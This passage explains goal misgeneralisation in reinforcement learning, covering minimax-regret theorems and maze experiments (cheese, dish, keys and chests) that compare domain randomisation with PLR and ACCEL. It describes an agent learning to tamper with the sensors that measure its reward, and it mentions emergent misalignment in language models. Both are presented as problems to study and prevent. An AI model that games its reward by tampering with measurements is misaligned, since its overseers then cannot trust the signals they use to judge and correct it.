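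Maximising the worst reward would not work as well as minimising the worst regret. If walls surround the cheese in one maze, every policy scores 0 there, so all three policies have the same worst reward. The best possible score in that maze is also 0, so their regret there is 0 and the maze does not affect a comparison of worst regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low in levels that are very easy or impossible, and highest in levels that are hard but solvable. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the levels with the lowest reward, the agents failed even at the ordinary task. In most runs, impossible mazes made up about 80 per cent of the selected levels, compared with about 18 per cent of the mazes with the cheese in the corner.

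### The two theorems

The theorems assume finite sets of levels, situations and actions, and a policy that observes everything relevant about its level. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than $C$ below the best score for the true goal. These levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. The other levels are non-distinguishing in the sense defined earlier, so any policy that is best for the proxy goal there is also best for the true goal.

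As argued earlier, training on average reward can stop at a proxy-following policy when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. The first theorem extends this argument to deployment, where such a policy can fall more than $\beta C$ short on the true goal. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, a policy that looks nearly perfect in training could fall more than 0.72 short in deployment.

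By the second theorem, any policy whose worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best on the true goal in deployment, however small $\alpha$ is. In the example, such a policy loses at most 0.02. A policy that can see its level can act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible worst regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, including those in deployment.

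The contrast is a little less striking than it looks. The first theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome, and the second assumes that training has already produced a policy within 0.02 of the best in every level, which is much harder than achieving this on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best for every mix of levels must satisfy the minimax condition. The condition is therefore another way of describing a policy that generalises everywhere, and it remains to be seen whether training can produce one.

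The guarantee still holds if the search for the worst level is imperfect, but it loosens in proportion to the search's error. It weakens more seriously if the policy can't see everything. Suppose two mazes look identical, but the cheese is hidden on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the mouse can try only one side. No policy can have a worst-case regret below 0.5. Minimax training then doesn't require regret below 0.5 in any other level, so a policy that follows the proxy half the time elsewhere could still qualify. The researchers suggest a refined rule that keeps reducing regret in the remaining levels.

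### How the algorithms find distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and touching the dish ends the episode. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests and earns points only for opening them. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that pursues keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it needs.

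They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with none and with nothing else. All the agents learned with the same algorithm, PPO, but three methods chose their levels:

- Domain randomisation draws new levels from the fixed training mix, so it represents ordinary training.
- Robust prioritised level replay, or PLR⊥, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It estimates the agent's regret in new levels, saves those where it is highest and trains the agent only on stored levels.
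- ACCEL does the same, but also makes small random changes to the levels it has just used and saves the results if their regret is high.

In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls and the mouse's starting position but not the cheese. It could therefore make many versions of a distinguishing level it had already found, but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

Both regret-based methods require a value for the best possible score in a level. The researchers tried both a practical estimate (the highest score the agent had achieved in that level) and an exact calculation. For the keys and chests, the exact calculation checks 21,600 possible orders of collection in each level, which is practical only in a small game.

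### Results in the mazes

To avoid misgeneralisation with domain randomisation, about 10 per cent of training levels had to distinguish the intended goal from the proxy in the corner and keys games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. With smaller shares, agents still did well in ordinary levels and competently pursued the proxy in the distinguishing ones, so they had not simply lost capability. The 2 per cent that greatly helped in CoinRun is not enough in every game.

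All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner game when 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing levels, and some needed less. The best combination, ACCEL with the exact calculation, was robust in all three games at every share above zero. At the smallest share, only about 16 of the 1.6 million levels that domain randomisation uses in the two cheese games would be distinguishing levels. ACCEL draws about as many new levels, so its advantage comes from saving and copying the few useful ones.

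The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run, because they have to test levels before choosing them. Training domain randomisation for longer did not always make it match them. In the dish game, it gradually stopped misgeneralising with training beyond the usual 200 million steps when distinguishing levels made up 0.1 per cent of the training levels. With smaller shares, it did worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

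Part of the failure in the dish game was induced deliberately, by giving the agent six identical maps of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. In the linear model used earlier to explain proxies, six copies of the proxy would leave the intended feature with one seventh of the credit. With a single map of the dish, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Adding maps made domain randomisation much more likely to misgeneralise but made little difference to the regret-based methods. This suggests that choosing better levels can overcome a network's preference for an easy feature.

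### Remaining failures

Most of the regret-based methods still misgeneralised when distinguishing levels were rare enough. In the corner game, the researchers also kept one maze fixed and moved the cheese between 122 positions. Some agents that did well overall failed to get the cheese in some of these positions.

The practical estimate caused a worse failure in the keys-and-chests game, where ACCEL underperformed domain randomisation. Suppose the best possible score in a level is 3, but the agent has never scored more than 1 there and scores 1 again. Its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0, so the method discards a level that could have corrected the agent. An agent that follows a proxy more consistently is also less likely to reach, by chance, the higher score that would reveal its mistake.

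*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes a different estimate of regret, Maximised Negative Advantage, and reports substantially better performance with it than with existing estimates. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead selects levels by learnability, favouring those the agent solves only some of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think learnability might also reduce misgeneralisation, though nobody had tested this when they wrote. It could work in CoinRun, where agents sometimes hit the coin by accident, but it would probably not select a maze in which the agent never reaches the cheese.

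When training contained no distinguishing levels, the methods in the main experiments had nothing to amplify. Even then, a version of ACCEL that could also move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, prevented misgeneralisation. This did not require identifying the proxy feature, but it did require allowing ACCEL to change the right part of the level.

### What each remedy requires

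Changing the environments and separating hypotheses both need situations in which the goals come apart, but they use these situations differently.

| | Changing the environments | Separating hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the goals differ | The agent must be able to train in them | Unlabelled examples are enough |
| Correct reward in those situations | Needed | Not needed at first |
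| A way to choose between candidate goals | Not needed | Needed |

When a correct reward is available, changing the environments is usually the better choice, because it doesn't require the intended goal to be on a list of candidates or a person to recognise it. CoinRun has such a reward, since the game can detect when the agent touches a coin anywhere in a level. In the concept extrapolation experiment, the researchers had 50 levels with randomly placed coins and chose to withhold the reward. The harmless examples that prevented emergent misalignment in language models work similarly, because they show the correct behaviour where the narrow and broad lessons differ.

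Designers can't use this remedy if they can't create the distinguishing situations before deployment, for example because their simulator leaves out the part of the world that will change. It also fails if the reward is wrong in those situations. In the example of the diamond and the sensors, a reward based on the sensors would be highest when the agent successfully tampered with them. An algorithm that searched for high regret would then look for situations where the agent could have gained by tampering but didn't, and training would teach the agent to tamper. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding high-regret situations, but with a faulty reward this would make the problem worse.

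Separating hypotheses can help when designers have examples of the new situations but no reward for them. It doesn't help if the features always occur together in those examples, if no candidate matches the intended goal, or if nobody can tell which candidate does. If designers have no situation before deployment in which the goals differ, they can't use the data to tell the goals apart with either remedy, and any solution has to rely on other knowledge, such as what a language model learned in earlier training.

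### Combining the two

The two could be combined by using separated hypotheses to find the levels in which a reward is most needed. Suppose a method has produced two candidate rewards, $R_0$ for the corner and $R_1$ for the cheese, and let $\pi^{R_0}$ be a policy that pursues the first. A search could score each level by

$$G^{R_1}(\pi^{R_0};\theta),$$

which is how much the corner policy loses if the cheese was the real goal. The score is zero when the cheese is in the corner and can be close to 1 when it is elsewhere. A person could judge what the agent should do in a few high-scoring levels, and the agent could then train with the reward that matched those judgements. Repeating the search with the candidates reversed would find levels in which the cheese policy loses by the standard of the corner reward.

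Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not discuss this combination, so its value is untested. It would reduce the number of situations that people have to judge and would not require a correct reward in advance. But it would still need a level generator that can separate the goals and a list of candidates that includes the right one.

A system could also skip the human judgement and minimise its worst-case regret over the two candidate rewards. If it has time to collect the cheese and then visit the corner, it can satisfy both with little loss of reward. If it has time for only one, the problem is like that of the two identical mazes, because the policy's observations don't show which reward is the real one. Choosing at random gives a regret of about 0.5 under each reward, and no policy can achieve a lower worst-case regret until someone supplies the missing information.
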